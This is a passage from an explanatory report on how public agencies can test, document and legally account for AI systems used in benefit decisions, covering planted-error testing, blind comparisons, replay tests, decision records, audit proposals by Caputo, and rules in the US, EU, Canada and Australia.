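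Airports have automated this. Their X-ray software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. If a screener reports one, the software reveals that it was a test and removes it, and she examines the bag again. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these projections to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners who caught more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people carried real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

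Screeners caught only 79% of the real items, but a higher share of the projected ones. Some projected images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise images they have seen before. A catch rate for planted errors is therefore more useful for comparing one year with another than for estimating how many real errors reviewers catch. Planting errors also keeps reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare, so the result may not apply to an office that doesn't do it.

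Suppose reviewers in the benefits agency catch 39 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 65%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 76%. If the system makes 1,000 errors a year, reviewers may be missing 240 to 480 of them. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so whether 65% is good enough depends on how often the system is wrong and how often reviewers overturn correct outputs. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers overturn 5% of correct outputs, they need to catch more than 45% of errors, and even the bottom of the interval is above that. If the system is wrong in only 5% of cases, they need to catch more than 95%. The agency should therefore plant correct outputs too, to measure how often reviewers overturn them. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because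 of how the airport's system recorded them.

The agency should not use 60 planted errors to rank reviewers, because with 20 reviewers, each would see only three. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed about 100 projected items for the scores to meet the minimum standard of reliability, and several hundred for them to be reliable enough to justify serious consequences.

Houston's public crime laboratory tests its analysts with fake cases. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how the laboratory's quality division buys blood samples, invents suspects and submits the evidence under the names of cooperating police officers. Analysts who correctly report a test case win a $10 coffee card, and those who guess wrong owe the director a dollar. Some analysts noticed that the handwriting on the forms was too neat, so the quality staff began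 writing with their other hand. A fingerprint specialist recognized a planted crowbar because the prints on it didn't match the way people hold one.

Withdrawing the cases takes planning too. The quality division puts fake fingerprint records into a regional database in batches of five, and the sheriff's office removes them after each round. For firearms tests, the division uses guns that have no record in the national ballistics database, so a test cannot link someone's gun to an invented crime.

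*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts completed 901 planted samples from 2015 to 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. They made no reported errors in 381 toxicology cases or in 25 firearms cases. Because there were far fewer firearms cases, these results put the true error rate below about 0.8% for toxicology but only below about 11% for firearms.

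The laboratory did this without a substantial budget increase, but it already had a dedicated quality division, which smaller laboratories may lack. It aims for planted cases to make up 5% of its work. A benefits agency could use a language model to write fictitious files cheaply, but caseworkers might learn to recognise the files' style.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has tested health insurance subsidies by applying for them with fictitious identities. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the federal marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. Some of the applications GAO submitted that year gave invalid Social Security numbers. Of 20 further fictitious applicants, 18 had subsidised coverage as of September 2025, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025).

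GAO says these results are illustrative and do not generalise to everyone enrolled. They also cover only applicants the marketplace should have rejected. To detect wrongful refusals, a benefits agency also needs to submit test claims that should be approved.

### Having people decide some cases blind

Planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought to invent. To find unexpected mistakes, an agency can have people decide some real claims without the system. The agency picks claims at random and gives each one to a caseworker who cannot see the score or the AI summary. A second caseworker handles the same claim in the usual way. If they disagree, a senior panel decides without knowing which caseworker gave which answer. The claimant gets one decision, chosen by a rule set in advance, such as always using the panel's answer when there is one.

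Caseworkers disagree even without AI, so the agency also needs to measure how often two blind caseworkers differ. Suppose the assisted and blind decisions differ in 18% of 500 claims, and two blind caseworkers differ in 15% of another 500. The gap is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5, so the system may not have changed how often decisions differ. The rate of disagreement matters less than which decision the panel thinks was right and whether the disagreements mostly hurt one group of claimants.

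The Houston laboratory uses a version of this for firearms. Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced that a second analyst would examine evidence without knowing what the first had found. The Dane County bail trial was a similar test in a public institution. Judges saw a recommendation in a random half of the cases, and the trial compared those cases with the rest, so nobody had to decide a case twice.

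Comparisons can also favour AI. In a Swedish breast screening trial with about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual reading of scans by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.1 in the other group, and had 44% fewer scans to read.

The sample has to include cases that the system would leave alone. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns at random, in addition to those that look suspicious. If it audited only the suspicious ones, nobody could tell how much underreporting there was in the rest. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to show that differences in underreporting did not explain why the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The agency does not collect data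 on race, so the researchers estimated it.

Of these tests, blind comparison takes the most work per case, because people make the whole decision again. It can also be falsely reassuring. If the system learned from the same caseworkers' past decisions, the two may agree because they share a mistake, such as counting gaps in treatment against claimants.

### Replaying old claims before an update

In a replay test, the agency keeps a fixed set of past claims exactly as the system received them. Before it installs an update, it runs them through the old and new versions. Suppose it replays 10,000 claims and gets these results:

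| | New version grants | New version denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version granted | 6,600 | 400 | 7,000 |
| Old version denied | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The total number of denials is unchanged, but the two versions treat 800 people differently.

The next step is to identify the claimants whose outcomes changed. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 claimants have gaps in their treatment records, and this group accounts for 280 of the new denials but only 60 of the new grants. Its denial rate has risen by about 15 percentage points, while everyone else's has fallen. An official with the authority to change policy should decide whether the agency wants this shift.

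The agency also needs to run the old version twice on the same claims, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If the two runs differ on 150 claims, the update probably didn't cause all 800 changes. The replay shows only which answers changed. To find out whether the new answers are better, caseworkers would have to decide a sample of the 800 claims without seeing either version's answers.

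The computing needed to replay old claims through a new version is usually cheap, but storing the old inputs securely and reading the cases whose results changed take work. The results can mislead if the supplier trained the new version on the same claims, or if next year's claimants differ from last year's. A replay also leaves out the caseworkers, who may react differently to the new version.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already runs many companies' face recognition algorithms on the same images. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million images, including visa and border-crossing photographs. They found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some demographic groups as for others, depending on the algorithm. In 2011 guidance, US banking regulators recommended testing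 an adjusted model alongside the original.

For benefit decisions, a replay before every update is best treated as a proposal, because right answers are less clear in disability claims than in face recognition or bank models. Caputo's idea of a material model change would require new legal process when an update amounts to amending the rule that the system applies. A replay would also make that idea practical by giving the agency evidence of whether an update does this.

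### Changing one fact

The tests so far don't show whether the reason in the refusal letter affected the outcome. To find out, an agency can change one fact at a time and rerun the claim, as in the earlier example of the surgeon's letter and the gap in treatment. If the stated reason is the real one, correcting the problem it names should turn the refusal into a grant, or at least raise the score, and changing something the refusal letter doesn't mention should have no effect.

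Since a claim can fail on more than one ground, a tester should also correct all the problems the letter lists at once. If the claim still fails, the letter left something out. Suppose she tests 200 refused claims this way and only 30 are then granted, or 15% (95% interval about 11% to 21%). The agency should not send letters like the other 170, because a claimant who did everything they implied would still have been refused.

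The results mean little if the changed file is unrealistic. If one medical report describes excellent health and ten others describe very poor health, the system may treat the one as a mistake. With language models, officials also need to run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from random variation. The software is cheap to run, so most of the expense is the time spent writing believable changes.

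Because caseworkers also shape the decision, the agency could test them too, by sending different versions of a fictitious claim to different caseworkers at random. Governments have long run similar tests on other people. For a 2012 study, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for more than 8,000 paired tests, in which two equally qualified people of different ethnicity asked about the same home. Agents mentioned about 11% fewer available homes to Black renters than to white renters.

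Outsiders ran a test of this kind on a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and published their analysis in 2023. They ran made-up recipients through the model and found that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's risk score. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after its own audit office criticised it.

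The method can therefore show what drives a government risk score. The closest evidence that officials could also use it routinely to check the reasons in decision letters comes from laboratory work, such as the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues.

### Working without the system

An agency can also schedule times for staff to work without the AI system. Each caseworker might decide ordinary claims without it one day a month, and once a year a whole office might work as if the supplier had gone offline. Managers would record how long the claims took, have someone check the decisions, and note which tasks nobody could do.

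Having caseworkers decide some claims without the AI system maintains their skills and tests whether the agency could stop using it if it had to. Suppose a caseworker decides 24 claims a day with the system and 8 without it. Working without it one day in 20 cuts her output from 480 claims a month to 464, or about 3%. If the agency assigns the claims for those days at random, it can also use them for the blind comparison, which offsets some of the lost output.

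Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it was concerned that constant use of autopilot could erode their skills. But in 2016, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

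What staff practise matters as well as how often. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. Similarly, a caseworker might still be able to fill in the forms but no longer be able to judge a difficult claim, and testing her only on easy claims would not reveal this.

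The 2026 colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues in Norway ended with a phase in which the doctors worked without AI again. This phase took place once, for research, and doesn't show how many days a month without AI are enough. Scheduled work without AI is a sensible proposal for benefits agencies, but its details are largely guesswork. Staff may also try harder during a drill than in a real three-week outage.

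### Who should run the tests, and when to stop

The people who bought the system or depend on its speed should not choose the test cases or mark the results. Houston's quality division reports to the laboratory's management but is independent of the sections it tests. In the unemployment programme, state staff investigate the cases, but federal software selects them and the Department of Labor publishes the results. A benefits agency could combine the two approaches by having its own quality team run the tests while an audit office draws the samples and repeats some of the tests. GAO's use of fictitious applicants shows that an outside auditor can also test an agency without its help.

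Small agencies may not have enough cases or staff for this. A town that checks 40 refusals out of several hundred and finds no failures can say only that the true failure rate is probably below about 7%. Several towns with the same product could pool their tests. The Houston article suggests that crime laboratories could similarly exchange planted evidence to cut costs.

Before it sees any results, the agency should write down what result would make it stop, because a bad result will be easier to explain away if it decides this afterwards. Stopping doesn't always have to mean switching off the whole system.

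| Result | What should stop |
|---|---|
| Staff cannot find grounds for more than an agreed share of refusals | Refusals that rely on the score |
| Reviewers catch too few planted errors to improve on the system | Relying on their review as a safeguard |
| Blind decisions are clearly better than assisted ones | Use of the system for that type of claim |
| A replay shows a policy change that no authorised official has approved | The update |
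| Correcting every stated problem rarely changes the outcome | Letters that give those reasons |
| Staff cannot decide claims without the system | Further cuts to experienced staff |

The limits are policy choices, and the agency has to allow for chance when it applies them. Suppose it decides to suspend score-based refusals if staff cannot find grounds for more than 2% of them. If staff cannot find grounds for 12 of 300 sampled refusals, the rate is 4% and the 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, entirely above the limit. If the number is 8, the interval runs from about 1.4% to 5.2%, and the agency cannot tell whether the true rate is above 2%. It should then have people decide new refusals while it checks more files, because claimants could otherwise be refused without grounds during that time.

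A single serious case can also justify stopping, whatever the percentage. If a changed-fact test shows that the system refuses people because of their nationality, the agency doesn't need to review 300 files to know that this is unlawful.

All of this depends on the agency having another way to assess claims. An agency with 60,000 refusals a year and 20 people who can assess a claim without AI will find it very hard to suspend the system, however bad the results. It should therefore try working without the system for a period early on, while it still has enough experienced staff to act on what it learns.

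## Records, named responsibility and legal duties

An agency may have to rerun a claim years after deciding it, and it can do so only if it kept the system's original inputs. The Dutch crackdown on childcare benefits began in 2013, and parents were still asking in late 2019 why officials had suspected them. By the time someone asks, the supplier may have retired the model and the caseworker may have left.

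### What a decision record has to hold

A good record lets a stranger retrace the decision without interviewing anyone. Here is a possible record for the disability claim, with invented details.

| The record holds | Entry for the disability claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Application form, 11 medical reports and treatment dates from the hospital database. The transfer leaves out physiotherapists' letters. |
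| System version and settings | Scoring system 4.2, installed March 3. Scores below 40 count as "unlikely to qualify". |
| Output | Score of 31. Main factor reported by the software: nine months without treatment. |
| What the caseworker saw | The score and the file, but not the factors behind the score |
| What she changed | Nothing. She opened the file at 10:42 and confirmed the refusal at 10:47. |
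| Instructions for the letter | "Explain the refusal by reference to the medical evidence." |
| Letter | Version of the language model, its full draft, and the caseworker's edits (none) |
| Who answers | The caseworker for the refusal. The head of disability assessment, who approved version 4.2 and the cut-off, for the score. |

An appeals officer who read this could see in a minute or two that the letter discusses seated work, while the score depended mainly on the treatment gap. She could also see that this happened because the caseworker never saw the factors and the instructions steered the language model towards the medical evidence.

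The record still cannot show what the caseworker was thinking for those five minutes. The software may also be wrong about which factor mattered most, so someone should check by changing the treatment dates and rerunning the claim on the same version of the system. A version number is of little use once the supplier has deleted the model, so the agency needs a contract that keeps old versions available. The agency should also save the letter the language model wrote, because the same instructions may produce a different one next time.

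Storing the records is cheap, because 200,000 claims a year at 5 megabytes each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Protecting that many medical files costs more. Staff may also reasonably object if managers use the timestamps to hurry them.

The last row names two people because they made different choices. If the record named only the caseworker, she would have to answer for a cut-off she did not set. Naming only the person at the top is not enough either. Australian social security law treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the department's secretary, so whoever held that office was formally responsible for Robodebt's debts, but the debt notices still did not explain the calculation.

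### What US agencies may discard

In 2026, the National Archives told US agencies which AI material they have to keep. Its memorandum, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, explains that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt or output becomes one depends on what happens to it, such as whether the agency relies on it in a decision, circulates it or puts it into an agency system. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the Archives sees no "one size fits all" approach. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that agencies do not have to retain material from AI use for "personal convenience".

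Keeping every chatbot query would bury the important ones, so some rule like this makes sense. But suppose the caseworker asks a chatbot to summarise the claimant's file, reads only the summary and confirms the refusal. She might say the summary was for personal convenience, although she relied on it to decide. Even if the agency accepts that the summary is a record, it might class it as "intermediary", and the National Archives guidance allows agencies to destroy intermediary records once the next record exists. Here the next record would be the refusal letter, so the agency could keep that after-the-fact rationale and destroy the summary the caseworker relied on.

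The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, and other laws may require an agency to keep more records. An agency can also choose to keep more, and probably should for decisions about individuals.

### Caputo's dossier

A decision record covers one claim. Caputo proposes a second kind of record for the system behind all the claims, which he calls a Model and System Dossier. An agency would have to compile one whenever it adopts an AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would describe:

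- what the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether reviewers use their discretion in practice
- where its training and operating data come from, including known gaps
- how well it performs, overall and for different groups and types of case
- how testers tried to make it fail, and what the agency did about the failures
- how the agency watches for declining performance, and what result triggers a review
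- which explanations the system can produce, and their known limits
- every change to the system, and the reason for it
- who owns it, who can authorise changes and who reviews it
- what the supplier's contract allows the agency and auditors to see

The amount of detail required would depend on the stakes. A system that sorts the post would need much less than one that recommends refusing disability benefits. If a supplier claimed something was a trade secret, the agency would have to explain what was missing and why. A court could also order confidential disclosure to the challenger's experts.

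Agencies already document some of this under guidance from the White House budget office. But Caputo would make the dossier part of the administrative record, so that someone challenging a decision could argue in court that the agency had tested the system badly or ignored a known fault.

Agencies can use contracts to get at least some of the documents from suppliers. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Defense Department guidance under which contractors may have to provide model or system documentation and must answer written notices about suspect outputs within 15 business days. The guidance concerns whether language models are truthful and ideologically neutral, but a benefits agency could use similar terms to ask for old versions and advance notice of updates.

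### Notice of material changes

The second proposal concerns model updates. Caputo calls an update material if it significantly changes outcomes, the factors that drive them or who is affected. Switching to a different type of model might also deserve closer scrutiny than retraining the old one on new data. Agencies would set thresholds in advance, such as a given change in the share of claims refused.

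After a material change, the agency would update the dossier, give notice and explain what it expected the change to do. If rerunning old claims through version 4.3 of the scoring system showed that it refused more people with treatment gaps, the agency would have to announce this even if the overall refusal rate had not changed.

Caputo is less clear about how much process this should involve. He describes the duty as lighter than full notice-and-comment rulemaking. But he also argues that when a model change materially alters the standard an agency applies, the agency has in effect amended its rule and should follow the existing process for amending rules. For many rules that process is notice and comment, which can take years. An agency that wanted to fix a fault quickly would need to know which process applied, and a supplier that ships updates every month could not wait for the agency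 to find out.

### Deference to audit

US courts have traditionally given some weight to an agency's technical expertise. Caputo proposes that they instead consider whether the agency had its AI systems properly audited. If the agency had compiled the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification, a court would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Otherwise, the court would review the decision more sceptically. A challenger could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

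Courts would depend on the auditors. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, which may share their colleagues' blind spots, with outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the inspectors general. A central office would review the highest-stakes systems. He accepts that several of these bodies would need more technical staff.

When a system is found unlawful, judges would often do better to send the matter back to the agency than to cancel every decision the system influenced. Cancelling them all could leave millions of people without a decision, including many whom the fault did not affect. An exception would be a system that has systematically refused people who qualify.

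### Reasons or audits

Caputo rejects a more familiar alternative, making agencies explain AI-assisted decisions in terms a court can evaluate. He argues that this invites after-the-fact rationales and shows only that the agency "can tell a good story" about the output.

Cofone, by contrast, argues in his essay that courts and agencies still have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, even where AI makes that harder. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The essay draws on a longer article, *Institutional Accountability and Legitimate Inference in Algorithmic Adjudication*, forthcoming in the Cambridge Forum on AI Law and Governance. Pasquale has some sympathy with this view, since he welcomes the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's ideal of legal decisions that AI enhances but does not replace.

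In the disability claim, an audit might well have found the problem with treatment gaps. But auditors mostly compare groups that the law protects, and people who stopped seeing a doctor are not such a group. If nobody thought to check, the system could pass. Even a system that is right in 95% of cases gets 10,000 of 200,000 claims wrong, and the warehouse worker cannot learn from a certificate of accuracy whether hers is one of them. She would have to find a specific flaw in the dossier, probably without a lawyer, after receiving a letter about seated work.

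A duty to defend the reasoning helps her more directly. The agency would have to argue that nine months without treatment is good evidence that she can work. That is a weak argument, because people also stop treatment when they cannot pay for it or when the doctor has nothing left to offer. But the agency would have to make it only if it knew, or admitted, that the gap in treatment drove the score. Otherwise it could defend the refusal by citing the evidence on seated work, and a language model would write that defence very well, which is the risk that Caputo describes.

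The two positions are closer than they first appear. Caputo wants claimants to receive individual explanations that reflect the actual reasons for a decision, and wants auditors to test them against how the system behaves in similar cases. He would also require agencies to describe how they settled value-laden questions, such as which errors to tolerate. But he doesn't want courts to accept a good explanation as proof that the system works.

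They still seem to conflict when a system is accurate on average but nobody can state its grounds in a single case. Deference to audit could protect a refusal based on such a system, but a duty to defend the reasoning could not be met, however good the average. The stricter rule seems right for refusing someone an income, since a person cannot rebut a statistic about other people's claims. An audit may be enough when the system only chooses which files to open first.

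The agency could meet the stricter rule without preparing 60,000 separate defences a year. Most refusals probably rest on a few dozen grounds, so the agency could test which ones its system uses and defend each once, in public. Caseworkers would still have to check that the ground applies to the person refused.

### The law in four jurisdictions

No country has adopted all of this. The main US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025). It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, though Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises how much stayed the same. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). These include a documented assessment of each system's purpose,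 data quality and likely effects. If a system falls short of the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it.

The EU's AI Act, a statute, goes into more detail. It treats AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Under Article 26, a public body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a system. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and how they can complain.

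These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. A Dutch parent who asked in 2019 about a check in 2014 would have needed a five-year-old record. Other EU or national laws can require logs to be kept longer.

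Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been binding on federal departments since 2019. It covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. It must update the result if the system's functions or scope change. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

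Australia's Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted this and consulted on a framework in late 2024, but Parliament does not appear to have passed one. Some narrower changes are further along. A federal policy phases in requirements during 2026 and 2027 for agencies to keep a register of AI uses and name an owner for each significant one. From December 10, 2026, privacy law will also require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make, or substantially contribute to, decisions that significantly affect people.

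The four sets of rules would treat the disability claim differently, since a caseworker confirms every score.

| | Does the scoring system count? | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Only if the agency accepts that the score is a principal basis for the decision | Since April 2026 |
| European Union | Yes, because it builds a profile of the claimant | From December 2027 |
| Canada | Yes, if a federal department uses it | Already in force |
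| Australia | Probably, but mainly for disclosure | From December 2026 |

### The human reviewer and the high-impact label

The US rules are the easiest to avoid. Critics suspect that agencies avoid the high-impact label by citing the person who signs off. There is some support for this suspicion, since 110 uses lost the label in the 2025 inventory.

Agencies reply that a tool that helps an official differs from one that decides. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, made this distinction in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category. The distinction has some merit, because reviewers would have less time for the systems that matter if every spelling checker and translation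 tool counted as high-impact.

But whether a score is the principal basis for a decision is a factual question that a signature doesn't settle. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the recommendation changed few decisions, so the county could fairly say that judges decided. Suppose caseworkers grant 40% of claims scored "unlikely to qualify" when they can't see the score, but only 5% when they can. Seeing the score would then turn seven out of eight grants into refusals, no matter who signs them. An agency that wants to drop the label could run this comparison on a few hundred cases and publish the result.

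The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made the high-impact label more important. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that DHS's previous directive required human oversight of any AI used for significant or final decisions, while the directive that took effect in September 2026 requires it only for high-impact uses. An office could therefore argue that a system is not high-impact because humans review it, and the directive would then no longer require that review. DHS still forbids relying solely on AI output to deny government benefits, which limits how far this could go.

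The new directive also allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions on particular uses. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive a law or governmentwide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, objects that waivers have no independent review, public notice or expiry date. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which belongs to DHS, told FedScoop that its use of AI remains subject to the applicable governance and reporting requirements. This doesn't answer Bowman's objection, because those requirements include the waiver provision. The directive does identify the official responsible for a waiver, but people outside the department could hold that official to account only if they learned of it.

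### What auditors found

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration recently examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose its work. ExecutiveGov reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance. Four had no records of data-quality testing.

Staff told the inspectors that they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but managers "did not prioritize documenting" the checks, according to the inspectors, quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. The agency therefore could not show what staff had checked, and a successor could not repeat the checks. The systems drew on a data warehouse that, according to its web page, users should not rely on in place of the source systems for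 operational decisions.

The IRS agreed with the recommendations. It said it had introduced standard data checks in July 2026 and would complete the missing assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. It described the systems as "currently deployed", so it had apparently not stopped using them, although an agency can waive some of the practices. IRS managers said that as of July the Treasury had not given them guidance on implementing the memorandum. Five systems are too few to estimate how common such gaps are in the rest of the government.

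GAO reviewed AI at the IRS in March and found that the inventory left out several contractor-supplied AI tools that help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency. The inspectors counted 225 uses at the IRS in December 2025, while the Treasury's public inventory had 61, according to FedScoop. The two lists may follow different rules about what to include, but a taxpayer reading the public one would not know that.

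The IRS policy on AI governance makes its chief data and analytics officer responsible for the inventory and for arranging independent reviews of every high-impact use. The acting officer signed the reply to the inspectors. But GAO found that although several bodies oversaw individual uses, none managed AI investments across the agency. It also warned that staff cuts and the lack of a plan for missing AI skills made failure more likely.

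Federal agencies have had to disclose their AI uses since 2020, but the Small Business Administration did not publish an inventory until March 2026. Collins (2026), in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, reports that agency officials believed they had nothing to report from 2021 to 2023. In 2024 they kept an internal list but did not publish it, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. That year Senator Joni Ernst asked why the agency had not reported uses it had publicly acknowledged, such as detecting fraud in its loan programmes. The agency accepted GAO's recommendations to write procedures and assign responsibility for reporting.

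These reviews mainly looked at documentation, inventories and management, and did not establish whether the IRS systems choose the right tax returns. If courts deferred to audits like these, an agency could earn deference by completing its forms even if its system worked poorly. The audits would therefore also have to test the system and its reviewers.

### Whether more paperwork would help

Every record described here adds paperwork, which is part of what made government hard to follow. Caputo raises this objection to his own proposal and replies that a system-level audit serves many decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the amount of government it covers. He concedes that if audit costs instead rise in step with the complexity of the models, the dossier is "another sediment layer" and his proposal fails.

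If a dossier takes 400 hours to prepare, that is about seven seconds per claim for a system that scores 200,000 claims a year. Making caseworkers write an extra five-minute note on every claim would take nearly 17,000 hours. But a small agency with 200 claims a year would spend two hours of dossier work on each. Frequent updates also add work. Ten updates a year, each needing 100 hours of testing and notices, would take more time than the dossier itself. His argument therefore works best for large agencies with stable systems. Small agencies would have to share the work or do without such systems.

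Lawsuits could also make the dossier longer, as they did with the preambles to rules. Caputo expects a clear audit standard to reduce defensive writing, but he also wants challengers to be able to sue over deficiencies in the dossier, which would lead careful lawyers to add pages. A fixed format with a fixed list of tests would limit that growth better than an open-ended duty to be thorough.

The objection applies least to the decision record. Software can fill in most of it, it fits on one page, and a claimant or an appeals officer can read it without knowing anything about AI. An agency that can produce only one of these documents should choose the decision record.

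## What citizens, courts and legislatures can do

The warehouse worker in the disability claim has received a letter about seated work and has a deadline to appeal. She should appeal even if she can't yet say what was wrong with the decision. A Dutch claimant usually has six weeks to object, and a US Social Security claimant has 60 days to appeal. An agency in the EU has a month to answer a request for personal data and can extend this to three months, so she could lose her right to appeal if she waits for the answer first.

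She can then write to the agency with these questions.

| What to ask, in order | A useful answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did software score, rank or summarise my claim? | "Yes, it scored your claim before a caseworker opened the file." | "A member of staff made the decision." |
| What did the system and the caseworker have in front of them? | The score, any summary and a list of documents | Copies of what she sent in |
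| Which facts counted most against me, and what would have changed the result? | "The nine-month gap in treatment. Without it, your score would have been above the cut-off." | The paragraph about seated work again |
| Who set the cut-off, and who can change it? | A named official | The name of the supplier |
| Can you rerun my claim on the version you used, with the mistake corrected? | A new result and a version number | "We no longer have that version." |

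"A member of staff made the decision" may well be true, but it leaves out what that person relied on. One poor answer doesn't prove much, because the person who opens the post may never have seen the scoring system. The citizen should write again, this time to the official responsible for the system. If that official repeats the first answer, or gives a different reason each time, the agency probably cannot reconstruct its decision, and the citizen can tell the tribunal so.

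If the agency says the answer is a trade secret, it may be withholding the real ground, or the supplier may never have told the agency what it was. She will probably need a regulator or a court to find out which. Meanwhile, she should send evidence on every ground she can think of, including why she stopped seeing a doctor.

### The right to a true explanation in Europe

The leading European case on these questions began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", but this explanation did not fit the refusal, because the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

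In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person in CK's position demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An after-the-fact rationale would not meet that standard. Nor would a mathematical formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the decision even if its system is complex.

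The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. An agency can find this out by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the claim. Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain any difference between its real assessment and the one it described to her.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

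CK's own experience is less encouraging. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and the decision became final. The Vienna authorities then refused to enforce it, although the company had given her no further information. She sued again, and the new court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed her data, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check this, she would also need a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

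The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won a final decision, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling. The ruling also did not give her everything on the expert's list. CK has a right to a true explanation, but a regulator or court may have to verify it for her.

The warehouse worker has a further difficulty, because this right covers decisions based solely on automated processing and a caseworker confirmed hers. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the same Court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. She could argue that the agency's caseworkers draw just as strongly on its score. It would help her to compare how they decide with and without the score, but only the agency can do that.

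### When Article 86 applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fits her case better. As worded in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" from most kinds of high-risk system, so it still applies when a human signs the decision. She could ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An agency might offer the paragraph about seated work as the main element. A court would then have to decide whether Article 86, like the GDPR, requires the agency to give the actual reasons for its decision.

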